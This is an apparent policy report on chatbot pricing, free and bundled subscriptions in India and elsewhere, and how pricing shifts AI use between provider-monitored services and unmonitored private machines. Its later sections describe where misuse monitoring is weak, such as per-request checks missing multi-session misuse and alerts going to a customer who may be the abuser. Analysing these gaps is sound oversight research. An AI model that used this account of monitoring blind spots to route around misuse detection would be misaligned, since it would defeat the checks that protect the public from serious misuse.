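ChatGPT's free plan stayed free and Plus stayed at $20, so price changes can't explain either rise. Most of the increase probably came from the new default, though people were also curious about a new model, and OpenAI was adjusting subscribers' message limits in the same few days.

After the change, free users with the router were about as likely to use reasoning as $20 subscribers had been before it, when they chose models themselves. The fee can explain at most the 17-point gap that remained between the two groups, and probably only part of it, because people who want reasoning are more likely to subscribe.

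Because so few people pay, the default mattered most for free users. If 950 of every 1,000 daily users were on the free plan and 50 were on Plus, the number using reasoning would rise from at most 13 to about 79, with free users making up nearly nine-tenths of the increase. Subscribers probably visit more often than free users, so their real share of the increase would be larger.

Altman's figures cover only the first three days after a heavily publicized launch. They count anyone who used reasoning at least once in a day, so a free user who got one reasoned answer counts the same as a subscriber who got fifty. Altman's post also omits how long the models reasoned, and a router that makes a model think for only two seconds can produce a high share of users with little compute.

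Four months later, in December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching free and Go users, who make up most of its users, to reasoning, though they could still ask for it. WIRED reported that reasoning was slower and more expensive, and that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. A stronger model that takes a minute to answer may be worse for someone who wants a quick reply, which a study of price alone would miss.

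OpenAI has not published the share of free users who chose reasoning after that. People had largely ignored the menu for switching models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users*. If free users press Think as rarely as they picked a reasoning model before GPT-5, removing the limit on Think in August 2026 will have changed little.

Paid access does not guarantee use either. OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) found that 14% of people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly had never used reasoning, 19% had never used data analysis and 12% had never used search. Their employers had already paid, so these features were free to try. Among daily users, the shares were 3% or lower. That suggests experience matters, although people who find a tool useful are also more likely to use it daily.

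In January 2026 OpenAI reported that its typical "power user" used about seven times as much of ChatGPT's thinking capabilities as its typical user. The company called this a capability overhang, meaning that people use much less of the technology than they could. The comparison doesn't separate free users from subscribers, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from their plans. Some of the gap also follows from the definition of power users as the people who use the most.

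### Who pays

In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, so about 6% of users paid. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, had estimated in *2025: The State of Consumer AI* that about 3% of AI users worldwide paid for a service. Menlo's figure covers every company's chatbot and includes people who use one only occasionally. Both figures leave out workers whose employers pay.

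There is much less evidence on who pays for a chatbot within a country than on who uses one. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 American adults in early 2025 and found that 34% had ever used ChatGPT, including 58% of those under 30. The share was 52% among people with a postgraduate degree and 18% among those with no more than a high school education. These figures mix free and paid use, and anyone could try ChatGPT for free at the time, so price can't have caused most of the difference between groups. Interest, skills and the kind of work people do must explain much of it.

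Payment probably adds to those differences. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 0.24% of a household income of $100,000 and 1.2% of an income of $20,000. People in office jobs are also more likely to have tasks worth $20 a month to them, or an employer who buys the subscription. Because people who can afford a subscription are also more likely to want one, even a good survey of subscribers by income could not show how many poorer people would subscribe at a lower price.

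Students are partly an exception, because companies want to attract them as customers. Google has offered college students a free year of its Pro plan. Such an offer lets students use strong models regardless of their current income, but access still depends on education, since young people who aren't in college are excluded. The offer may also work as a long free trial. A student who gets used to 100 strong-model prompts a day and then loses them has more reason to pay than one who never had them. Phone companies and governments have since tried the same thing on a larger scale by giving away plans.

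### Whether free plans spread capable AI

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at a billion people a week in August, when the company removed the limit on free text messages. In March, free users could send only ten messages every five hours. The new free model was also better than the one it replaced.

OpenAI's own test also suggests that the gap in ordinary chat is modest. The company asked several models financial, medical and legal questions that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common from Luna, the free model, than from GPT-5.5 Instant, the old default that free users had in the spring. They were 68% less common from Sol, the stronger model for subscribers. Luna would therefore give about 38 faulty answers for every 32 from Sol, or about a fifth more.

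The Decoder disagreed with this picture. It found the difference in quality easy to notice in its own tests, and said free users no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. It also described an earlier case in which the small, fast model got a data analysis completely wrong and the larger one did not. OpenAI replied that free users had only gained compared with what they had before. The Decoder accepted that, but worried that many people assume everyone gets the same ChatGPT.

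Both sides can be right because one compares free users' models with what they had before, and the other compares them with what subscribers have. Someone who wants to understand a medical letter is better off if the free model improves, whatever model subscribers have. The gap matters most when people are competing for something, such as a job, a contract or a university place. They may be worse off if rivals have a much stronger model, even though the free one has improved too.

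Agents make the gap wider than the test of factual questions suggests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) described the model, released in September, as bringing agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. Subscribers on differently priced plans can give agents quite different amounts of that work.

- Free users have limited use of Codex and Work. OpenAI lets them schedule three tasks, each running at most once a day.
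- Plus subscribers can have Work log in to some websites for them, for example to book an appointment, and can start tasks automatically when a message arrives.
- Subscribers who pay $100 or more can get a "dot", an agent running on Astra with its own computer in the cloud that keeps working between conversations. OpenAI introduced dots in late September, at first outside most of Europe.

The cost of agents makes this difference hard to remove. At the same price per token, paying for one of the agent tasks that Bai and colleagues measured would take about 1,200 times as much advertising revenue as a free conversation about code. Free users doing a task by chat also have to spend time reading each answer and carrying out the steps, which a subscriber can leave to an agent.

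That argument depends on agents staying expensive and on people having work worth giving them. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly, and Luna shows that a free model can improve a lot in a few months. If free plans keep following paid plans closely, the gap will amount to a short delay before free users get today's paid agents. So far, free plans have caught up faster in chat than in agents.

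Trials that assign access at random could show what paid versions are worth to people, separately from who chooses to buy them. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), is one of the largest, with 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies. Half received a license for Microsoft's assistant inside their email, documents and meetings. In the last three months of the six-month trial, the 80% who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email. The researchers found no change in the number or type of tasks people did. The trial is better evidence about a paid assistant built into office software than about a stronger model, and people in both groups could have used a free chatbot.

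A smaller trial suggests that access to a stronger model may not narrow differences between people. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, which was then limited to paying subscribers in ChatGPT. On average, the adviser made no measurable difference to their profits and revenue. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Both groups had the same model for free, so the difference came from how they used it and what they needed.

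## AI subscriptions given away by phone companies and governments

People in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the previous period. The share was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates, the highest of any country. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports a share of 24.7% in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries), where use was growing nearly twice as fast as in the Global South. If about a fifth of working-age people live in the North, the earlier world average of 16.3% implies a share of roughly 14% in the South.

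These figures are estimates. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Microsoft takes anonymized usage data from its own products and adjusts it for how many people have devices and how much they use phones. The result depends heavily on those adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone. Microsoft also counts someone who uses a free chatbot the same as someone who pays for a stronger one.

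Anthropic instead compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. In August 2025, this ratio was 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, so use per working-age person was 17 times as high in Singapore as in India. A country can score low because few people use Claude or because each of them uses it little. Anthropic (2026) still found a link between use and GDP per person in data from November 2025. But richer countries also have more office jobs, computers and English speakers, so the link doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the price of a subscription.

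### What a subscription costs in India and the United States

Companies charge similar prices for their standard plans in India and the United States. In India, 18 months of Google AI Pro would cost 35,100 rupees, or 1,950 rupees a month, which is close to the American price of about $20. By World Bank figures, GDP per person in 2024 was about $86,000 in the United States and $2,700 in India. A year's subscription at $20 a month therefore costs 0.3% of GDP per person in the United States and 9% in India. Most Indians earn less than GDP per person, which includes company profits and the incomes of the very rich.

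A lower flat fee can bring in people whom a $20 fee excludes. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India at 399 rupees a month, less than $5 and about 2% of GDP per person. TelecomTalk reported that the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers in the country more than doubled in the first month, though from a small starting number. The plan was still a flat fee with an allowance, so the increase came mainly from the lower price.

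### The free year of ChatGPT Go

Two months later, OpenAI offered 12 free months of Go to anyone in India who signed up during a limited period starting November 4, 2025, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported. Existing paying subscribers got the free year too. At the time, Go included GPT-5 with higher limits than the free plan, larger uploads and a longer memory, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Offers Free One-Year ChatGPT Go Access in India Starting November 4*.

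The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Indian users' spending inside AI apps fell immediately, by 22% in November and 18% in December, to more than a third below its October level. India accounted for about 20% of the world's downloads of generative AI apps but only about 1% of in-app spending. The spending figures exclude payments made on websites, but the timing of the drop fits a giveaway that also covered existing customers.

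OpenAI said in February 2026 that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week. By November India had more weekly users than any other country, and twice as many as in January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). The executive, Prabhjeet Singh, gave no totals. The free year of Go may have contributed to the growth, but OpenAI also removed the limit on free text messages everywhere in August, and the count includes people who never took the offer. OpenAI was already selling Go in nearly 90 markets when it announced the free year, so comparing India with similar countries where people still had to pay would give a better estimate of what the free year added.

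The first free years of ChatGPT Go ended on November 4, 2026, and subscriptions renew at 399 rupees a month unless the user cancels, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026). Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (2026) reported that some people who tried to cancel were offered three months at 99 rupees a month after saying in a survey that the price was the problem and they would use Gemini instead. Singh described turning users into paying subscribers as a challenge.

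Even an exact count of renewals would be hard to interpret. Some people will pay for a month or two because they forgot to cancel, and a fixed bill does little to remind them. Others will cancel and keep using ChatGPT, since by late 2026 the free plan had the same small model as Go and unlimited text. Both plans also show advertisements in India, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. The number of people still paying in the fourth or fifth month would better indicate whether the free year created customers.

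Suppose 100 people took the free year and 10 of them would otherwise have paid 4,788 rupees each. OpenAI gave up 47,880 rupees. If 15 of the 100 now pay, OpenAI has gained five subscribers, who together pay 23,940 rupees a year. Those five would have to stay for two years to make up the lost fees, and longer if OpenAI also has to recover the cost of serving the 85 who don't subscribe. Advertising would shorten that time.

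### Gemini with Jio and Perplexity with Airtel

The other two large Indian offers came through phone companies. In July 2025 Airtel, the country's second-largest network, began offering its 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search engine. In October Google offered 18 free months of Google AI Pro to customers of Reliance Jio, the network whose cheap data brought many Indians online after 2016.

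| Offer | Who qualified | What they got | Usual price a month | Free period | First renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro with Airtel | All Airtel customers | More searches, choice of models including GPT-4.1 and Claude | about ₹1,400 | 12 months | July 2026 |
| Google AI Pro with Jio | Adults on an unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more | Google's standard paid plan | ₹1,950 | 18 months | Spring 2027 |
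| ChatGPT Go | Anyone in India who signed up in time | GPT-5 with higher limits | ₹399 | 12 months | November 2026 |

Of the three offers, Jio's gave access to the strongest model, which was Gemini 3.1 Pro in spring 2026, while Go subscribers mostly got quick answers. The Hindi newspaper Pratahkal reported the conditions of the Jio offer in October 2026, and Madhyamam reported which models the Airtel offer included.

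The Jio offer was free only to people who already bought a fairly expensive phone plan. Someone whose plan cost 50 rupees less had to pay the difference each month to get an AI subscription worth 1,950. The poorest customers, who buy the cheapest plans, could get the subscription only by buying a more expensive bundle. Jio had 533.3 million users in September 2026, and they used 23 exabytes of data a month, according to Free Press Journal's *Jio At 10* (2026). That is about 43 GB each, so most of the people who could claim the offer already used the internet a lot.

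Jio stopped giving the plan to new users in November 2026, according to *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users* (Chouhan, 2026). No user's free period ends before spring 2027, so it will be some time before anyone knows how many will pay 1,950 rupees to keep the plan.

The Airtel offer has run longer and had a messier end. Partway through the free year, Perplexity asked users to add a valid payment method to keep their subscription. Business Today (2026) reported that the Airtel app still showed the original terms, without this condition. Perplexity told users by email that the change was meant to protect the program for legitimate users. The change also made subscriptions renew automatically unless users cancelled, and it shut out people who couldn't pay online or didn't want to risk a charge. Airtel closed the offer to new customers on January 16, 2026, and replaced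 it with a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool (Rahul M (2026), in *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000*).

By August 2026 the first free years had expired. Perplexity's downloads in India had collapsed, but use was holding up and revenue was rising, according to Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) ("In India, Perplexity's crazy bet is finally starting to pay off"). The rise started from almost nothing. In the second quarter of 2025, before the deal, Perplexity had no notable in-app revenue from India, while ChatGPT took in $9 million there, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*. Customers who joined in the last weeks of the offer still have free access until January 2027. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that some people kept using Perplexity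 and some of them paid for it.

None of the companies' statements includes the share of eligible customers who claimed an offer and used it. The closest substitute is Sensor Tower's data, cited by Khaleej Times, on the share of an app's monthly users who open it on a given day. In India in November 2025, that share was 46% for ChatGPT, 20% for Perplexity and 14% for Gemini. If many people claimed a free plan out of curiosity and seldom went back, the share would be low. However, the Jio offer was only weeks old, and some of Gemini's monthly users may have opened it by accident because many Android phones come with it installed.

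### Why the companies gave subscriptions away

In the phone deals, each company gets something that costs the other little. The AI company reaches hundreds of millions of customers without buying advertisements. The phone company gets a benefit with a high sticker price, which gives customers a reason to stay. Inc42's *Airtel Rethinks Its Power Play With Perplexity Deal* notes that the phone company can offer this benefit with little cash of its own. Storyboard18's *Airtel's bold bet* adds that AI use might raise data consumption and Airtel's revenue per customer. But Indian plans usually include a daily data allowance, so extra use raises revenue only if it leads customers to buy a bigger plan.

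Airtel and OpenAI presented their offers as serving the public good. Airtel's managing director said the partnership would help customers deal confidently with digital trends, and OpenAI said its free year supported the IndiaAI Mission, a government program. Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, was more skeptical. He told Rest of World, in an article reprinted by Scroll.in, that Perplexity was less well known than Gemini or ChatGPT and needed users in order to stay competitive and raise more money. He pointed out that Perplexity's valuation had risen after the Indian offer began. In effect, the companies' subscribers and investors elsewhere were paying for Indian users, in the hope of a return later.

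Data is another motive. Sagar Vishnoi, co-founder of the think tank Future Shift Labs, told Khaleej Times that free plans help fill gaps in the data used to train AI, which has lacked information on how people in the region behave. Conversations in Indian languages could be especially useful, since companies have far more text in English. Users would benefit from better models in Hindi or Tamil, but they get the subscription partly in exchange for their conversations, and someone who accepts a free plan through a phone app may not know that.

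PoweredbyAI's *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* describes a future in which these plans are less generous. In 2025, people in the US spent about 21% more time a week on leading chatbot apps than people in India. A Sensor Tower analyst expected spending in India to grow only gradually, with cheap plans, phone bundles and very small payments remaining important for keeping users. Small payments would make Indian AI pricing more like prepaid data bundles again.

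### How the offers compare with free Facebook

The offers resemble Free Basics, Facebook's free set of websites, because a phone company and a foreign technology company chose one product and made it free. Free Basics removed the data charge for a few sites, whereas Airtel customers using Perplexity still used up ordinary data. The telecom regulator's 2016 ban on Free Basics covered data prices that vary with the content, so it does not seem to apply to a free subscription that runs on ordinary data.

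The offers were also less likely to bring anyone online. Claiming one required a smartphone and a data connection, and in Jio's case an unlimited 5G plan. Free Basics tried to reach people who bought no data, though most of its users turned out to be online already. An AI giveaway can still introduce AI to people who have never tried it, or give a stronger model to people who use a weak one. For people who already had a chatbot they liked, the offers mainly favored one company over another.

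Hoskins, who studied zero-rating in four countries, would bar the practice in highly concentrated markets or under exclusive deals. By that standard the phone bundles look questionable. Airtel advertised the Perplexity offer as exclusive to its customers, and Jio and Airtel together have close to 900 million users. An Indian start-up selling a chatbot for 300 rupees would have had to compete with products that were free for a year or more, and it would probably have struggled to get a similar deal with the same networks.

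Competition between the giveaways weakened this effect. ChatGPT Go was available on every network, so a Jio customer could use both it and Gemini. A doctoral student in Hyderabad told Khaleej Times that he used the free plans of both. Chatbots are also easier to leave than phone networks, because a user can ask another one the same question within seconds. People are more likely to be tied to a chatbot by what it remembers about them and by the files and habits they have built up over the year, so the longer memory in Go has a commercial purpose. A rule that let users move their history to another service would reduce lock-in without ending the free offers.

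### Subscriptions bought by governments

Governments have bought access too, mostly for schools. Estonia announced its AI Leap program in February 2025 and agreed with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for schools and universities. For the first year, beginning in September 2025, the program planned to cover about 20,000 students in the 10th and 11th grades and to include and train 3,000 teachers. Greece signed an agreement with OpenAI in September 2025 that included a trial of ChatGPT Edu in secondary schools.

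A school program gives an account to every student in a class, including those who would never have signed up and those whose parents couldn't pay. It therefore removes the effect of income on access more completely than a free offer that people have to claim, such as a phone bundle. The accounts could help or hurt learning, since students can use a chatbot to understand an essay question or to avoid writing the essay. Giving accounts to some schools a year before others, and comparing their students on exams taken without AI, would show which effect was larger. Estonia's plan to start with two grades makes such a test harder, because students in different grades take different courses.

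Singapore's government said in its 2026 budget that citizens who took selected AI courses would get six months of free access to premium AI tools. Requiring a course makes it less likely that public money pays for unused accounts. But people who sign up for a course usually already want to learn about AI, and many might have bought a subscription anyway. Any later rise in their use of AI would combine the effects of the course, the free access and their own interest.

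The UAE never gave every resident free access to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan, although many news sites reported that it would. The reports followed OpenAI's May 2025 announcement of a large data center project in the UAE, which OpenAI said would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. OpenAI did not mention free subscriptions in the announcement, and ChatGPT's ordinary free plan was already available there. The UAE's place at the top of Microsoft's ranking is therefore not evidence of what a free national subscription can do. The country's wealth, many office workers and almost universal internet access probably matter more.

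### AI without mobile data

Exempting AI apps from data charges would save most users little, because text uses very little data. A 75-word question and a 300-word answer come to about 2,250 characters, or roughly 2 kilobytes. Even if the app sends ten times as much data as the text itself, Vodacom's 15 MB bundle would cover more than 600 such exchanges. Voice, photos and uploaded documents use far more, so data charges are a bigger obstacle to using AI by voice, which matters to people who can't read well or don't write in a language the chatbot handles easily.

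Meta has an advantage over its rivals because its assistant is built into WhatsApp. Customers who buy one of the cheap WhatsApp-only bundles common in South Africa and Latin America can very probably use Meta AI on it, while other chatbots need ordinary data. ChatGPT was also available inside WhatsApp through a number that OpenAI opened in December 2024, but it left in January 2026 after Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from its service for businesses. Italy's competition authority had ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the rule in Italy while it investigated. An assistant inside a zero-rated app is the offer in this section most like Free Basics, because the price of data depends on whose AI a person uses.

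OpenAI's number could also take ordinary phone calls in the United States, with 15 free minutes a month. Callers need neither a smartphone nor an internet connection, and the allowance limits what each one can cost the company. The service started in a country where almost everyone has other ways to reach a chatbot. In India, OpenAI plans to reach new users through voice, Hindi and regional languages, and products for cheap Android phones, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* ("OpenAI: India overtakes the US to become ChatGPT's largest consumer market"). Those would help people who have a smartphone but little English. People with only a basic phone would still need a number to call, and most would pay for the call by the minute or out of a prepaid allowance.

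## How the way people pay affects what providers can monitor

When people use a free chatbot, a phone bundle or a metered plan, their prompts (the text and files they give the model) pass through a company's computers, where the company can check for fraud, hacking and other misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker, and when they do so on a private machine, nobody else sees the prompts. Monitoring coverage is the share of all AI use that passes through systems where someone checks for misuse. A change in pricing can alter this share, because some people who leave a metered service may keep using AI where nobody checks.

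### What a provider learns on each route

| Route to a model | Who the provider can identify | What it keeps | Who checks for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat without an account | Nobody by name, though it sees an internet address | Varies by company | The provider |
| Free account | Someone with an email address or phone number | Claude: prompts and answers, for safety purposes | The provider |
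| Subscription | The account holder and a payment method | Claude: the same as for free accounts | The provider |
| Metered API | The paying customer, but often not that customer's users | Claude Fable: prompts and answers for at least 30 days, by default | The provider |
| API or cloud service under a no-retention agreement | The paying organization | OpenAI: no prompts or answers once it has processed the request | Automated systems, without review by the provider's staff |
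| Open-weight model on a private machine | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody, unless the machine's owner does |

Paying gives a company more information about who holds an account, but it needn't change how closely the company monitors that account. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company already kept what people typed on its Free, Pro and Max plans for safety purposes, and the stricter rules it introduced for its strongest models in June 2026 changed nothing for those users. A Pro subscriber who starts buying usage credits keeps the same account, so moving from a flat fee to metered pricing should make little difference to what Anthropic sees.

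API customers are often businesses that build a model into their own products. The provider knows which business pays but may not know who typed the prompt. If a homework app sends requests from its 10,000 users through one API account, the provider has one customer on record.

A no-retention agreement, often called zero data retention, limits monitoring further. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep their prompts or answers after processing a request, and that its staff can't review them. Automated systems still check each request, so this use counts towards monitoring coverage. But they check requests one at a time, so they can miss some serious misuse that is visible only across many. Coverage therefore counts a quick automated check on an anonymous question the same as a month of stored logs.

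### Extra rules for the strongest models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for at least 30 days, including those on other companies' cloud platforms. It then deletes them unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, written for business customers by the research firm Forrester, warned that the rule overrode existing no-retention contracts and allowed no opt-out. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log each time an employee looked at it.

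*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, including some cases that involved credentials stolen from business customers. The most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. A system that discards each exchange immediately after checking it cannot compare that exchange with later ones.

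Customers who insisted that Anthropic not retain their data could keep using its earlier models under their old terms. The retention rule therefore gave them a reason to use a weaker model that Anthropic monitored less closely, though how many did so is unknown.

In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity, without showing its staff the text. Customers who choose the no-retention version must set up storage that they control, according to OpenAI's developer guide.

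Anthropic followed on September 1 with a similar design, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Business customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of the traffic for signs of stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable without any data being retained. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in late November that businesses could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers.

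Before Anthropic's change, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case and the vendor to keep the alert, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) ("OpenAI adds an AI safety layer that detects misuse without keeping company data"). He thought OpenAI's design was workable but hard for outsiders to verify, and said it moves the work of investigating to the customer.

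Sending misuse warnings to the customer organization should work well against a thief using a bank's stolen password, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the people misusing the model run the organization that receives the warnings. Limiting the arrangement to eligible customers reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Providers also restrict who can use some models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that anyone could use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 was open only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This fallback depends on what a person asks, unlike the one that starts when a subscriber runs out of allowance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company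 rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. The rating requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models from no-retention agreements.

All these rules depend on the model and the customer's contract. Whether pricing is flat-rate or metered matters indirectly, because it influences which model and contract people choose.

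### The privacy objection

Companies in regulated industries objected that they couldn't let an outside vendor keep their data. Many have rules about who may see privileged legal documents, undisclosed financial information or drug-safety reports, and adding a company that stores data can mean changing contracts and notifying every client. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* noted that Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it.

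The new arrangements are for organizations. Someone who discusses an illness or a divorce on a $20 plan may have equally good reasons to want privacy, but has no comparable option and much less bargaining power. Forrester still advises people to be careful about what they type into consumer plans.

Wider monitoring can reduce the share of use that providers can monitor if it drives careful users to private machines. Private machines aren't always better for privacy, though. In a survey of 1,411 developers published in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 26% named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge in using open models. A firm that runs its own model is also responsible for protecting the model and the logs.

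### What happens to coverage when use falls

Suppose people use 100 units of AI, 80 on monitored services and 20 on private machines. If the monitored services start charging by the token and lose 30 of their 80 units, the effect on coverage depends on where those 30 units go.

| What happens to the 30 units | Monitored use | Unwatched use | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 20 | 80% |
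| All 30 vanish | 50 | 20 | 71.4% |
| 10 move to private machines, 20 vanish | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| All 30 move to private machines | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Coverage falls by almost nine points even if nobody switches to private machines, because total use is smaller. A drop in coverage is therefore weak evidence that people are switching to avoid monitoring. The amount of unmonitored use is a better guide, but it doesn't measure harm. Thirty units of homework help on private machines are less worrying than one unit spent planning a cyberattack on a monitored service that fails to detect it.

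A small charge for extra use that had been free could plausibly cut 30 of the 80 units, or 37.5%, since the Berkeley subjects cut their traffic by about as much. But those subjects couldn't get the same speed for free outside the experiment, whereas AI users can sometimes switch to a comparable free service.

### Where people go when the price rises

To find out, someone would have to follow the same people before and after a price change, including their use of private machines. The largest public dataset on AI prices and demand doesn't allow this, but it has some useful evidence. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets people use hundreds of models through one account and pay by the token. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes records of more than 100 trillion tokens, mostly for the year to November 2025. The records used include the size, time and price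 of each request but not its text.

In a comparison across models, a 10% lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. If individual users responded that weakly, a provider would have to raise its price more than a hundredfold to lose 30% of its traffic.

That reading is almost certainly wrong, because better models usually cost more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost users about $1.96 per million tokens, 13 times as much as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at about $0.15, yet Sonnet had roughly one and a half times as much use. Many users presumably thought it was better. The comparison mixes the effect of quality, which raises use, with the effect of price, which lowers it. OpenRouter's customers also already paid for every token, so the data can't show what happens when extra use stops being free.

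Comparing a model's traffic before and after a sudden price change with that of similar models whose prices stayed the same would give a more believable estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open-weight models, raised its list prices on August 16, 2026, multiplying the price of output tokens by between 2.3 and 4.6, according to Mozilla. Because other companies can host DeepSeek's models too, the comparison would also show how many users looked for a cheaper host.

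Open-weight models grew to about a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of weekly use in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks a year later. The jumps coincided with the release of strong new models and lasted beyond the first few weeks, which suggests that people chose these models for their quality at least as much as because of price rises elsewhere.

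The trend continued in 2026. In Mozilla's August figures, open-weight models held eight of the top ten places by tokens. On August 3, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. The ranking covers only OpenRouter, whose users can switch models easily, so the share of open-weight models in all AI use may be quite different.

All of this traffic went to companies that host open models and charge for them, not to private machines. These companies can check for misuse if they choose to. Suppose that in the example 10 units move to a host and 20 disappear. Coverage is then 75% if the host checks for misuse and 62.5% if it doesn't. Someone leaving an expensive service would also find it much easier to switch to a cheaper host than to buy and set up a private machine.

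Mozilla's survey gives an idea of how hard it is to switch to open models. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, and another 29% used only open ones, so many people who face a higher price are already familiar with open models. But 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, and 23% named the complexity of deployment. Developers who had stopped using open models complained mainly about operating them, and complained about cost no more than those who still used them.

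Private machines also run weaker models than the headline comparisons suggest. On the index Mozilla used, the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

Because of the cost of hardware, moving to a private machine makes sense mainly for heavy users. A $10,000 machine that lasts three years costs about $280 a month before electricity. Buying one makes no financial sense for someone whose AI bill rises from $20 to $40 a month, but it does for someone whose agents would cost $1,000 a month at API prices, if an open model can do the work. After that, each extra task costs only the electricity, so a private machine works much like a flat rate. A few such users could move a lot of use, so counting the people who leave would understate the effect on how much use providers can monitor.

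Telecom evidence suggests that most lost use disappears rather than moving elsewhere. American households near their broadband caps mostly went without, though some South African families with tighter caps went to relatives' homes to get online, so people do go elsewhere when they value the use and have somewhere to go. For ordinary chat and small coding jobs, the 71% case is probably closer than the 62.5% case, because the work isn't worth the trouble of running a private machine. For people who run agents all day, the 62.5% case or worse is more believable.

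### How far behind open-weight models are

People give up less by moving to a private machine if the models they can download are nearly as good as hosted ones. Estimates of the gap vary with when researchers test and which skill they measure.

| Skill | Open-weight model | Behind the best closed models by |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best from the US) | 177 days |
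| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | 4–7 months |

The first two figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on its release on September 1. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's files came out on November 4. It had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open model had appeared. By then Fable 5.2 led with 368.

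By this measure, Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5.1 covered a level of ability that people could get in a downloadable model after about two months. Kimi's score doesn't mean it matches Fable at everything, and its users would still need the hardware to run it.

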